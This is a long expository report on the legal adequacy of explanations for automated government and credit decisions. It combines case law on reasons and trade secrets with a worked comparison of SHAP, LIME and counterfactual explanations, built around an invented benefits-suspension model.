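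After a 2015 school reform, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across the country. It sent some to distant provinces despite their listed preferences, while lower-ranked colleagues did better, and nobody could tell them why. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that automation suits large, repetitive procedures like this one. But it held that the algorithm must be fully knowable, including who wrote it, how they developed it, what priorities it applied and which data it treated as relevant. The authority also had to translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, in terms that citizens and judges could understand. The court ruled that the inability to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts was enough on its own to invalidate the procedure.

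Judgment 8472 of December 2019 added that an algorithm must not discriminate or be the only basis for a decision, and that a human must be able to check, confirm or reject its result.

The Italian standard requires more than the Court of Justice does, because the authority must both disclose the formula and explain it. It also assumes that there is a legal rule to translate. Someone at the ministry, or working for it, had decided how to rank preferences against seniority, whereas nobody decided that a late report together with a recent move should add 0.30 to a score. The office can describe that term accurately, but it has no legal rule to translate, so a learned model may fail the Italian test even when its formula fits on one line.

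### Grounds given at the time

An explanation can also be inadequate because it comes too late. The American rule that courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from converting shares they had bought during its reorganisation, relying on principles it attributed to earlier court decisions. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the order, and refused to uphold it on other grounds the Commission might have used. The Commission reconsidered, reached the same result based on its own expertise, and won in 1947.

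In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court applied the rule to the ending of a programme that protected about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. In 2017, the acting secretary gave essentially one ground for ending it, that the programme was unlawful. Her successor added policy reasons in 2018, while lawsuits were under way. The Court declined to consider the new reasons and found the original explanation inadequate. The department could elaborate on its first ground or take a new decision with new reasons. As Brandes recounts, the Court said that the rule promotes accountability and saves litigants and judges from having to respond to reasons that keep changing.

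If the office's letter gave the score as the ground for the suspension, a faithful post-hoc explanation of that score is permissible elaboration, even if an analyst produces it in court a year later. If the office's lawyers instead point to an odd payment in the claimant's bank statements, which nobody had examined before the suspension, they are giving a new ground. The same is true if they explain for the first time why a high score meets the legal conditions for suspension.

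An explanation can also misdescribe the model, which is a subtler problem. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* argues that LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, describe an approximation of the model, so a person who challenges the explanation is not challenging the model. If the approximation attributed the whole 0.65 to the late report, the office would be defending its decision, perhaps in good faith, on a ground the model never used. But a post-hoc method need not rely on an approximation. After the decision, the office can change L to 0, run the real model again and get 0.20. The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that post-hoc methods are structurally incapable of supporting a challenge.

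The safest course is to generate the explanation with the score and store both. An official who reads the explanation before deciding can then truthfully say that it formed part of the grounds for the decision. EU institutions must in principle give their reasons with the decision and cannot supply them for the first time in court, but German law lets an authority add missing reasons until proceedings end in the last court that examines the facts.

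### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their personal data whenever access would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and national law cannot fix the result in advance. A company that invokes a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Disclosure may be partial, but the GDPR's recitals state that the person should not be refused information altogether.

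Under the EU's trade secrets directive, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Courts may limit who can see sensitive documents to a small group, which must include the parties' lawyers and at least one individual from each party.

Balancing trade secrets against the right to an explanation may often leave the most valuable information undisclosed. Górski reviews earlier German and Austrian cases in which courts let companies describe the categories of data, the main factors and the role of automation while keeping source code and exact parameters secret. The courts did not require enough detail for people to recalculate their own scores. Since the Court of Justice does not require disclosure of the full algorithm either, many trade secret disputes should be avoidable. An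 office can tell a claimant that reporting on time would have kept them below the threshold, without publishing a formula. Secrecy matters most when the claimant suspects that this statement is false, because a regulator with enough expertise then has to check the statement against the model.

Public authorities have a weaker claim to secrecy than private lenders. In judgment 8472, the Italian Council of State gave no weight to the confidentiality of software suppliers, because suppliers who put their tools at the service of public power accept the transparency that goes with it. American courts have been more willing to accept such confidentiality, as in the *Loomis* sentencing case, discussed in the section on criminal justice. An authority can avoid much of the problem by securing the right to disclose when it buys the system. *Enabling contestation*, a study of AI used by courts, similarly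 argues that the right to an explanation should also be a substantive requirement, so that the system's design safeguards people's ability to contest decisions.

### Whether explanations help people cheat

Authorities also object that explanations help people to evade detection. In the benefits example, about 65 of every 100 claimants who reported late and recently moved have undeclared income, if the model's estimates are accurate. Suppose that all 65 learn how the model works and start to report on time, while the other 35 still report late. The 65 now score 0.20 and keep their payments, and the office suspends only the 35 who declared all their income.

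This is an extreme case, since honest claimants would also learn to report on time. Cofone and Strandburg argued in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that the danger is narrower than decision-makers tend to claim. People can cheat only if they can change a feature without changing what it stands for. Reporting on time takes little effort and is only weakly related to hidden income, so it is easy to exploit. Few people would cancel a house move to lower a score, although some might delay telling the office about it. If the office used wages reported by employers, a claimant could lower the score only by earning less or finding an employer willing to hide the wages.

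The objection is also much stronger for some decisions than for others. A tax office that picks returns for audit has good reason not to publish its selection criteria. Once it has audited someone and issued a bill, it can explain the bill by pointing to the undeclared invoices without helping anyone else hide theirs. The benefits office has instead stopped payments on the basis of a score suited to selecting cases for investigation. If it investigated first, it could keep some of its selection criteria confidential and still give full reasons for any suspension.

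French law comes close to requiring that separation. In the 2018 decision, the Constitutional Council held that an authority may not base an individual decision on an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without endangering certain protected interests, including the detection of offences. A French office that wanted to keep its fraud model secret for that reason would need an official to find other grounds for its decisions.

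### The charge of "regulatory fiction"

Górski doubts that technical explanations achieve much even when nobody withholds anything. Telling a rejected borrower that being 55 contributed 40% to the rejection may comply with a transparency rule, but the borrower can do little with that information. Górski calls such formal compliance without substantive effect "regulatory fiction". Lawyers who looked at outputs from common explanation methods were unsure how to interpret them, and tax lawyers found them completely unlike the arguments they normally use. Górski compares a credit score to expert testimony. A judge who relies on an expert still has to justify the judgment and cannot just report that an expert has decided.

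The evidence is narrower than the conclusion because it mostly concerns the raw output of tools made for developers, such as text with highlighted passages. A plain letter with the same information might do better. But other research also supports the conclusion. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts examined explanations of a credit decision and found them hard to understand and lacking in information. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues derived requirements for explanations from several fields of European and German law, including data protection, fiduciary duties and product liability. They found that each field requires different properties and that current methods do not fully provide them. The worst gaps were in correctness, meaning whether an explanation matches the model, and in estimates of how confident one can be in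 it. A method that suits a product liability claim may therefore be unsuitable for an access request.

*An uninterpretable right* discusses the law after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and argues that counterfactual explanations do not close the gap between statistical inference and legal justification. An accurate explanation of the 0.65 score leaves the same gap.

The legal justification that Górski calls for would set out the facts, the relevant provisions and an argument connecting them. But this justification could become a fiction too. Górski accepts that judges' published reasons may differ from what moved them, and suggests that language models, backed by logical rules, could one day draft justifications for credit decisions. If a program drafts a persuasive legal argument for every suspension that another program has already made, the letters will improve without any change in the decisions.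 A justification is worth having only if the authority relied on it when it decided, and the rule in *Chenery* exists to prevent authorities from substituting reasons written afterwards.

### A checklist and a model letter

No single law imposes every requirement below, but an explanation that meets them all should satisfy most of the regimes discussed so far.

| An adequate explanation must | Main source |
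|---|---|
| name the legal power and say why its conditions are met | duties to give reasons |
| state the facts found and the evidence for them | duties to give reasons |
| say what the system did and what officials did | AI Act, Article 86; French decree |
| list the personal data used and their origin | GDPR, Article 15; French decree |
| say in plain words how those data led to this result | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* |
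| describe the model actually used, faithfully | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* |
| rely on grounds that existed when the authority decided | *Chenery* and *Regents* |
| say what the authority has withheld and who can review that | follows from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* |
| say how to challenge the decision and by when | GDPR, Article 22; US due process |

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) similarly translates legal duties under the AI Act into properties an explanation should have, then ranks technical methods by how well they provide them. Such rankings can help an office choose a method for the fifth and sixth rows, but the first two rows depend on the office's own legal and factual work.

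Completing a form is not enough either. Online platforms in the EU must give users a statement of reasons when they remove content, including why the content falls under the rule they cite. Brandes examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining this. The exact number is uncertain because a language model did the coding, though Brandes checked it, but filling in the form had clearly not produced the required explanation.

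The following letter goes to the claimant in the benefits example. It is based on an invented Benefits Act that allows the office to suspend payments for 28 days if it has reasonable grounds to doubt a claimant's income declaration.

> We suspended your payments on 3 November 2026. A computer model made the decision, and no member of staff looked at your case first. The model used two facts. Our reporting system shows that your September income report arrived on 9 October, two days late, and our address records show that you moved on 21 September. The model used no information about your actual income. It estimated a 65% chance that you have income you did not declare, and we suspend payments at 50%. If you had reported on time, the estimate would have been 20%. If you had not moved, it would have been 25%. The two facts count for more together than separately because, in our past cases,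 people with both more often had undeclared income. We do not know why. If the estimate is accurate, about 35 in every 100 people in your position have declared everything. Section 14 of the Benefits Act allows us to suspend payments for up to 28 days if we have reasonable grounds to doubt your declaration. The model's estimate is our only ground, and we have not found that you have any undeclared income. If either fact is wrong, or you think the estimate is not a good enough reason, you have until 1 December to tell us. You may send bank statements or other evidence. An official with the power to restore your payments will review your case and write to you with reasons. You can also appeal to the benefits tribunal, or complain to the data protection authority about how we used your data. We have not withheld any information about how the model reached this result.

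The letter meets every requirement except the first two. It cites a legal power, but it cannot show that two facts unrelated to income are reasonable grounds for doubt, and it contains no evidence of undeclared income. Better drafting would not fix this, because the office never looked for such evidence. A claimant's lawyer would probably start with the sentence stating that the estimate was the office's only ground.

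The office could write the fourth paragraph only because it can read its formula. If the formula used hundreds of features, the office would first need a method for working out which ones had affected the decision.

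## Explaining a score by weighting its inputs

A feature attribution shows which features mattered most by giving each one a share of the score. LIME and SHAP are the two best-known methods for calculating these shares. Both work on models that nobody can read, because they only involve changing the inputs and recording the resulting scores. A reader can do the same calculations by hand for the two-feature benefits model and compare the results with the formula.

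### LIME: a straight line near one person

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. They reasoned that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply for people who closely resemble the claimant. LIME looks for a simple formula that holds in that neighbourhood:

1. Make many variants of the claimant's file by removing facts at random.
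2. Run the model on each variant and record the score.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is smaller the less it resembles the real file.
4. Pick a few features and fit the linear formula that comes closest to the recorded scores, with the heavily weighted variants counting most.

LIME finds the linear formula g that minimises Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², where z is a variant, f(z) is the model's score for it and g(z) is the formula's prediction of that score. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the real file. An analyst has to choose σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

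The benefits model allows only four variants. Suppose the office sets σ so low that the variant with neither fact, which differs most from the claimant, counts for practically nothing. The line then passes through the other three scores: 0.65 for the claimant, 0.20 for someone who moved but reported on time, and 0.25 for someone who reported late but did not move. The late report is worth 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 and the move 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40, which gives

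g = −0.20 + 0.45L + 0.40M

This formula matches the model's output for the claimant and for any single change to the claimant's file. For a person with neither fact, the model gives a probability of 0.10, but the formula gives −0.20, which is impossible for a probability.

If all four variants count equally, the best line is 0.025 + 0.30L + 0.25M, which misses each score by 0.075. This change to a setting in the explanation method lowers the weight of the late report from 0.45 to 0.30, although the model and the claimant are the same. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no faithful line may exist if a model is highly non-linear even close to the person. They suggested estimating how well the line fits and presenting that estimate with the explanation.

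### Shapley values: dividing up a difference

SHAP builds on a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing winnings among players who cooperate. Features take the place of the players. The amount to divide is the difference between the claimant's score and the average score of a reference group, meaning the people or values with which the office compares the claimant. The share of feature i is

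φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the average score when the features in S have the claimant's values and the others have values from the reference group. The last bracket is the effect of switching feature i to the claimant's value. The factor in front of it makes the sum an average over every possible order of switching the features.

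The office might compare the claimant with someone who neither reported late nor recently moved, or with the claimants it has previously investigated. Of those claimants, 80% reported late and 30% had recently moved, and the two facts were independent of each other.

| Values taken from the claimant | Average score, compared with a person with neither fact | Average score, compared with investigated claimants |
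|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.322 |
| late report only | 0.25 | 0.370 |
| move only | 0.20 | 0.560 |
| both | 0.65 | 0.650 |
| **Share of the late report** | **0.30** | **0.069** |
| **Share of the move** | **0.25** | **0.259** |

Two features can be switched in only two orders. In the middle column, switching the late report first raises the score by 0.15, from 0.10 to 0.25, and switching it after the move raises the score by 0.45, from 0.20 to 0.65. The average rise is 0.30. In the right-hand column, the same steps raise the score by 0.048 and 0.090, an average of 0.069.

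Both calculations are exact, but they rank the two features in opposite orders. A letter could truthfully attribute either 55% or 21% of the difference to the late report, depending on which calculation was used. Most of the investigated claimants also reported late, so lateness does little to explain why this claimant scored higher than they did, while moving house explains more because it is less common among them.

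The choice of reference group can even reduce a feature's share to zero. If the office compares the claimant only with people who reported late, switching that feature changes nothing and its share is exactly zero, even though the payments would have continued if the claimant had reported on time. Nationality would likewise get a share of zero if the office compared a claimant only with people of the same nationality, however heavily the model penalised that nationality. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the reference group as part of what the method calculates. A share reported without its reference group is incomplete.

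### What SHAP guarantees and what it approximates

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named SHAP and gave its main theoretical justification. They considered all methods, including LIME, that explain a score as a starting value plus one share per feature. They set out three properties that such a method should have. Local accuracy means that the starting value and the shares add up to the actual score. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no share. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its share does not fall.

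They proved that only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee them. For instance, the equally weighted line above gives the claimant 0.575 instead of 0.65. But the proof assumes that the function v has already been chosen. Shapley values divide the difference only after somebody has decided what a missing feature means, and the two reference groups above are two such decisions.

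In practice, SHAP also needs approximations, because with twenty features each share requires a comparison for each of 524,288 sets. Kernel SHAP, the version that works on any model, samples the sets and fits a weighted line, as LIME does. Its weights are chosen so that the fit leads to the Shapley values. In the benefits example, the line has to pass exactly through the claimant's 0.65 and the reference score of 0.10. It therefore predicts 0.40 for a person who only reported late and 0.35 for one who only moved, while the model gives 0.25 and 0.20.

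These errors come from the 0.30 that the model adds only when both facts are present. With this reference group, a Shapley calculation splits that 0.30 equally between the two features, so the late report gets 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 and the move gets 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. The claimant cannot tell from these two totals that neither fact was enough by itself.

Correlated features cause a different problem. Lundberg and Lee defined v using the average score among people who share the known features, then simplified the calculation by assuming that features are independent. The two versions can give different results for whether a feature contributed to the score. Suppose the file also records that the claimant rents, but the formula ignores this. Suppose too that, among the investigated claimants, everyone who recently moved rents and everyone else owns. Under the original definition, the move and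 the tenancy each get 0.126 and the late report gets 0.076. A letter based on these figures would list the claimant's tenancy as a reason for the score, although the model never used it.

Under the independence assumption, tenancy correctly gets zero, but the office must then score people who do not exist, such as homeowners who have just moved. This does no harm here because the formula ignores tenancy. A complex model, however, may never have been trained on such cases. Its scores for them can be almost arbitrary, yet they affect the shares calculated for real claimants.

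### Repeated runs and rival methods

Exact calculation is rarely practical, so the shares are usually estimated from sampled variants, and two runs on the same claimant can produce different shares. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified it as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

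Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP explanations change with the random choice of reference group. They explained each prediction five times using the same model, each time drawing a new reference group of 100 people. For a neural network that predicted repayment problems among 45,000 borrowers, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. The rankings were much more stable on two smaller datasets, where the usual top feature came first in about 96–97% of runs. Explanations were not reliably stable even when the model's prediction was confident.

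An office could hide the variation by always using the same random draw, but the ranking would still depend on that draw. Summarising the reference group as a few typical people also made the runs agree, but on the borrower data the top three features then often differed from those calculated with the full group. Larger samples help, and the computing time seems manageable. About 9,000 explanations took 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each, so an office could do several runs before it stops someone's payments.

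Repeated runs do not resolve disagreements between methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. One dataset described 4,937 defendants by seven features, which models used to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial tool, would rate each defendant as likely to reoffend. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods tended to disagree more on more complex models and on data with more features.

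The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-one had often found that the methods gave conflicting explanations, with different top features, a different order of features or opposite signs. In a separate online study, participants saw conflicting explanations of the same COMPAS prediction and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

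The two methods can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. LIME's 0.45 for the late report describes a small change to this claimant's file, while SHAP's 0.069 describes a difference from other people. The danger is that a letter presents one of these figures as the importance of the late report, without an explanation of what it measures.

### Whether a share predicts the effect of a change

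If the claimant had reported on time, the score would have been 0.20 instead of 0.65, and the payments would have continued. But a claimant who reads that the late report added 0.069 would naturally subtract it from 0.65 and get 0.581. That is still above the threshold, so the claimant would conclude that reporting on time would not have saved the payments. With the other reference group, the same subtraction gives 0.35, which is below the threshold but also wrong.

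*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this kind of mistake is not confined to odd examples. The result covers SHAP and other methods that are complete, meaning the shares add up to the difference from the reference average, and linear, meaning features that do not interact get the same shares as they would separately.

The core of the proof is to construct a model with any chosen share for a feature and any chosen response of the score to small changes in that feature. Such a model exists if the class of possible models is rich enough. Someone who knows only the share therefore cannot tell whether raising the feature would raise or lower the score. If they try to distinguish two kinds of response, their success rates on the two kinds add up to at most 100% in the worst case, which is no better than tossing a coin.

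The theorem applies to features that can vary continuously, such as income, although the researchers say a similar proof would work for features with more than a few separate values. It also requires a reference group that includes values outside the person's neighbourhood, and a flexible model class, such as neural networks. Most methods give the right answer for linear models. The theorem does not cover the benefits model, because its features are yes-or-no, but that model's shares mislead in the same way.

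Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the methods fail on ordinary models. They trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and explained the networks' outputs for 20 cases. They used the shares to infer whether raising a feature would raise the score, and whether the score was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better, but they also failed in many cases.

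They recommend instead asking a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. In one calculation with ten features, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether small changes in the features moved the score by more than 1%. This assumes that the score cannot jump abruptly, and the number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of features. But an authority that owns the model can answer a simpler question, such as what the score would be without the late report, in a single run.

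### Exact shares for features that did not matter

Some critics object even to Shapley values that are computed exactly. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the result. In the benefits case, the late report and the move are both relevant because together they guarantee suspension and neither does so alone. Marques-Silva and Huang showed that exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extended the result to yes-or-no models with any number of features, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proved that an irrelevant feature can get the largest share.

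*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a small example. A model has two yes-or-no features and gives the value 1 to everyone who has feature A. People without A get 1.5 if they have feature B and −0.5 if they do not. For a person with both, A guarantees the result and B makes no difference. Yet if all four combinations are equally common, A's Shapley share is zero and B's is 0.25. A's share is zero because fixing A first raises the model's average output by 0.25, fixing it after B lowers the average by 0.25, and the two effects cancel.

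B does affect people who lack A, and the SHAP shares correctly divide this person's difference from the average. But officials and claimants will probably read a ranking as a list of what decided the case, and here it would direct them to the wrong feature. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a similar example in which the features and the output vary continuously, so the problem is not limited to yes-or-no data.

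The critics have since become more favourable to Shapley's formula. Marques-Silva and colleagues attribute the flaws to averaging the model's output, and propose a different v, taken from the measurement of voting power. This v is 1 for a set of features if fixing them guarantees the result, and 0 otherwise. In the benefits case, only the two features together guarantee suspension, so each gets one half, regardless of which claimants the office has investigated before. These scores suit a letter about a suspension better than 0.069 and 0.259 do. However, according to *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), such alternatives are at least as hard to compute as the original.

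### When the authority chooses the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argued that these ambiguities matter most when the party giving an explanation and the party receiving it want different things. Developers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, LIME showed that a text classifier with 94% accuracy relied on meaningless words such as "Posting". But a body that expects a legal challenge would rather give an explanation that is hard to contest.

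Such a body can influence the explanation by choosing the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and the reference group. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained two types of model that agreed on 94% of predictions, and found different SHAP explanations for a patient on whom the models agreed. In another test, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

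An office could make any of these choices honestly. If the benefits office's reporting system had recently failed and logged many reports as late, the office might prefer to play down lateness. It could make the ordinary choice of comparing the claimant with people it had investigated before, and the weight given to lateness would fall to 0.069. An office worried about penalising people who move could instead use a person who had neither reported late nor moved, which would put the move second. Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately manipulate a model or its explanations to hide what the model relies on.

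Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the authority's explanation and test the model directly. With access to the code, the examiner could check that the authority had applied its method correctly, but could not prove that another reasonable method was the right one. They suggest that a society unwilling to give authorities this discretion to choose among methods should require interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

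Their claim that complicated models have no unique, true reason for a decision is true of shares, because no fact about the benefits model makes 0.30 more correct than 0.069. But without the late report the score would be 0.20, whichever method the office chose to explain it. A regulator could also limit the office's discretion by prescribing a method and a reference group in advance. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the office would still control the design of the model.

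### The case for SHAP

SHAP has advantages over competing methods. Its shares add up to the score, and a proof shows that they are the only shares that meet certain conditions, whereas LIME relies on rules of thumb. For models that combine many decision trees, which are common for tabular data, an exact version of SHAP avoids sampling noise. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) showed that the previous method for explaining individual predictions of such models was inconsistent, because a feature could gain influence in the model yet receive a smaller share.

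The most systematic legal argument for SHAP comes from Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, who compared ten methods in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including whether it names only features that influence the output, whether it misses any, and how stable it is. ChatGPT-4o drafted the scores from instructions, and the researchers checked them against the literature and changed every one. For each article of the Act, they combined a method's scores with the properties that the article requires to produce a number between 0 and 1.

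For Article 86, they treated stability, brevity and both kinds of faithfulness as mandatory, and resistance to manipulation as partly required. SHAP scored highest, at 0.80. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, came second at 0.68. SHAP led because it got full marks for naming only influential features and for missing none. LIME got 2 for each of these and 1 for stability.

Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP those marks only for exact values and noted that Kernel SHAP can be less faithful. An office with a large neural network would usually have to use an approximation. The full marks are also hard to reconcile with the example from *The Explanation Game*, in which the exact method gives zero to the feature that settles the result. The marks make more sense as a comparison. The researchers say the scores are meaningful only relative to the other methods they assessed, so SHAP can be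 the most faithful of the ten and still mislead a claimant.

The researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings did not change. They did not report testing the expert scores in the same way, though those scores matter more. If SHAP had scored 3 instead of 5 for each kind of faithfulness, their formula would give it 0.67 and Anchors would come first. Scores like these can help an authority draw up a shortlist and see where lawyers and engineers disagree. The scores do not measure how an explanation performs on a particular model, and the researchers warn against treating them as proof of legal compliance.

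### What an authority should disclose and test

An authority that uses attributions should choose the method, settings and reference group before it knows which decisions it will have to defend, and apply them to everyone. It should then tell the affected person:

- who is in the reference group, what their average score is and why the authority chose them
- which method it used, and whether the shares are exact or estimates
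- how much the shares varied over repeated runs
- which features counted for more together than separately

Before sending the letter, the authority should recalculate the shares with another defensible reference group and with a second method. If the order of the main features changes, the letter should not rank them. If the authority uses LIME, it should also check how well the line fits. When it first adopts a method, it can train a copy of the model on random labels, as Bordt and colleagues did, and see whether the explanations look different from those for the real model. The most useful check for an individual letter is to change each leading feature, rerun the real model, and compare the new score with the one a reader would expect from the shares.

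For the benefits claimant, an adequate passage might read as follows.

> We compared you with claimants we have investigated before, whose average estimate was 32%. In that comparison, your late report added 7 percentage points to your estimate and your move added 26. These figures depend on the group we chose, and they do not show what would have happened without either fact. If you had reported on time, the estimate would have been 20% and your payments would have continued.

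The percentage points would mislead without the last sentence. That sentence may or may not help the claimant show that the suspension was wrong.

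## Explaining a decision by what would have changed it

The last sentences of that passage tell the claimant what would have happened if the report had been on time. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what changes to the features would have produced a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such explanations to anyone who asks about an automated decision, even if the outcome was favourable or an official also considered the case. In their example, a lender tells a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000.

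They argued that this sentence has three uses. It helps the applicant understand the refusal, gives them grounds to contest it if the lender has the wrong income on file, and shows them what to change before applying again. They argued that none of these uses requires anyone to explain the model's internal logic.

### Finding the nearest different outcome

A complicated model may accept countless altered versions of a rejected file. Wachter and colleagues look for the one closest to the real file, by minimising

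λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's file, x′ is an altered file, f(x′) is the model's score for it and y′ is the score the person needs. The first term penalises missing that score, and the second penalises large changes to the file. The program repeats the search with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to y′. The search adjusts the file and keeps the model's internal numbers fixed, whereas training adjusts those numbers to fit people's files.

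Someone has to decide what counts as close, because pounds of income and years of age have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical person is from the median, and then adding up the results. Features that vary widely can then change more, and most features tend to stay the same, which keeps the explanation short.

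They showed how much this choice matters with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, an unscaled distance produced a grade average of 5.3, which is off the usual four-point scale. The scaled distance left the grade average at 3.3 and raised the exam score to 33.5. Both distances also changed the student's race to white, showing that the prediction depended on race.

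Authorities have good reasons to like this method. The explanation fits in one sentence and resembles what the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Producing it requires only the ability to run the model. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) report in *Robust to Which Model Change?* that half the searches using Wachter and colleagues' method took less than 0.004 seconds on a laptop. Anyone with access to the model can easily verify the result by running the altered file and seeing whether the outcome changes.

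*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares counterfactual explanations with the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, which usually list up to four main reasons. One way to choose these reasons, suggested in official guidance, is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. Counterfactual explanations tend to pick factors on which the applicant narrowly fell short, so the applicant may get useful advice without learning what counted most heavily against them.

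### Two true explanations of one suspension

The benefits office does not need a search, because only three other files are possible. Without the late report the score is 0.20, without the move it is 0.25, and without either it is 0.10. Payments would have continued in all three cases, but the last changes more than necessary. The office could therefore send either of these sentences:

> If you had reported your income on time, your payments would have continued.

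> If you had not moved house, your payments would have continued.

Both sentences are true and each changes one feature, but they direct the claimant to different facts. Only the first would help the claimant discover that a clerk had wrongly logged the report as late, and only the second would help them discover an error in the address record. An office that sends only one sentence therefore chooses which of its records the claimant is likely to check.

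A distance measure does not make this choice neutral, because the result depends on which population is used to scale the features. The median absolute deviation is zero for almost any yes-or-no feature, so the office cannot divide by it, but it could use the standard deviation instead. Among the claimants it has investigated, 80% reported late and 30% had moved. This gives distances of 2.5 for the late report and 2.2 for the move, so the office would mention the move, which has the smaller distance. If half of all claimants report late and a tenth have recently moved, scaling by that population gives distances of 2.0 and 3.3, and the office would mention the late report.

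*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines how a provider could exploit this freedom. In its example, a lender claims to prefer explanations with the fewest changes. He tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. He does not mention that changing only her gender would also have been enough. She follows the advice, gets a loan two years later and never learns that her gender affected the first decision.

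The lender could also choose his ranking rule after seeing the results. In another of their examples, the explanation with the fewest changes altered the applicant's gender. Ranking the same five by scaled distance put one that left gender unchanged narrowly ahead, at 1.025 against 1.044. Hinns and colleagues found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure may be unable to detect cherry-picking, because the normal variation among explanations is often larger than the effect of the manipulation. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

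The benefits office can avoid the problem by sending both sentences, but a model with hundreds of features may have more valid explanations than a letter can fit. Different methods also select different explanations. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows this with several algorithms for a single applicant in an Australian credit dataset. A better algorithm cannot remove every conflict, since *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves that no method can have certain combinations of desirable properties.

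### Features are not actions

The claimant can act on the first sentence by reporting on time in future, but can do nothing about the second. Designers of recourse methods often exclude features that a person cannot change, such as age, so that nobody receives advice they cannot follow.

This restriction makes sense for recourse but can remove the evidence needed to contest a decision. If a model penalised a nationality, a search that could not alter nationality would never reveal the penalty. Wachter and colleagues warn that, even without the restriction, an explanation that leaves a protected characteristic unchanged is not evidence that the characteristic was irrelevant.

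Changing one feature can also change others. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant told to earn more might find a better-paid job, which resets the length of employment, and be refused again despite reaching the recommended income. Another who waits for a raise might be approved below that income, because the added time in the job also counts. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (2020) found contradictory advice, such as telling a borrower to pay 30 to 59 days late less often but 60 to 89 days late more often.

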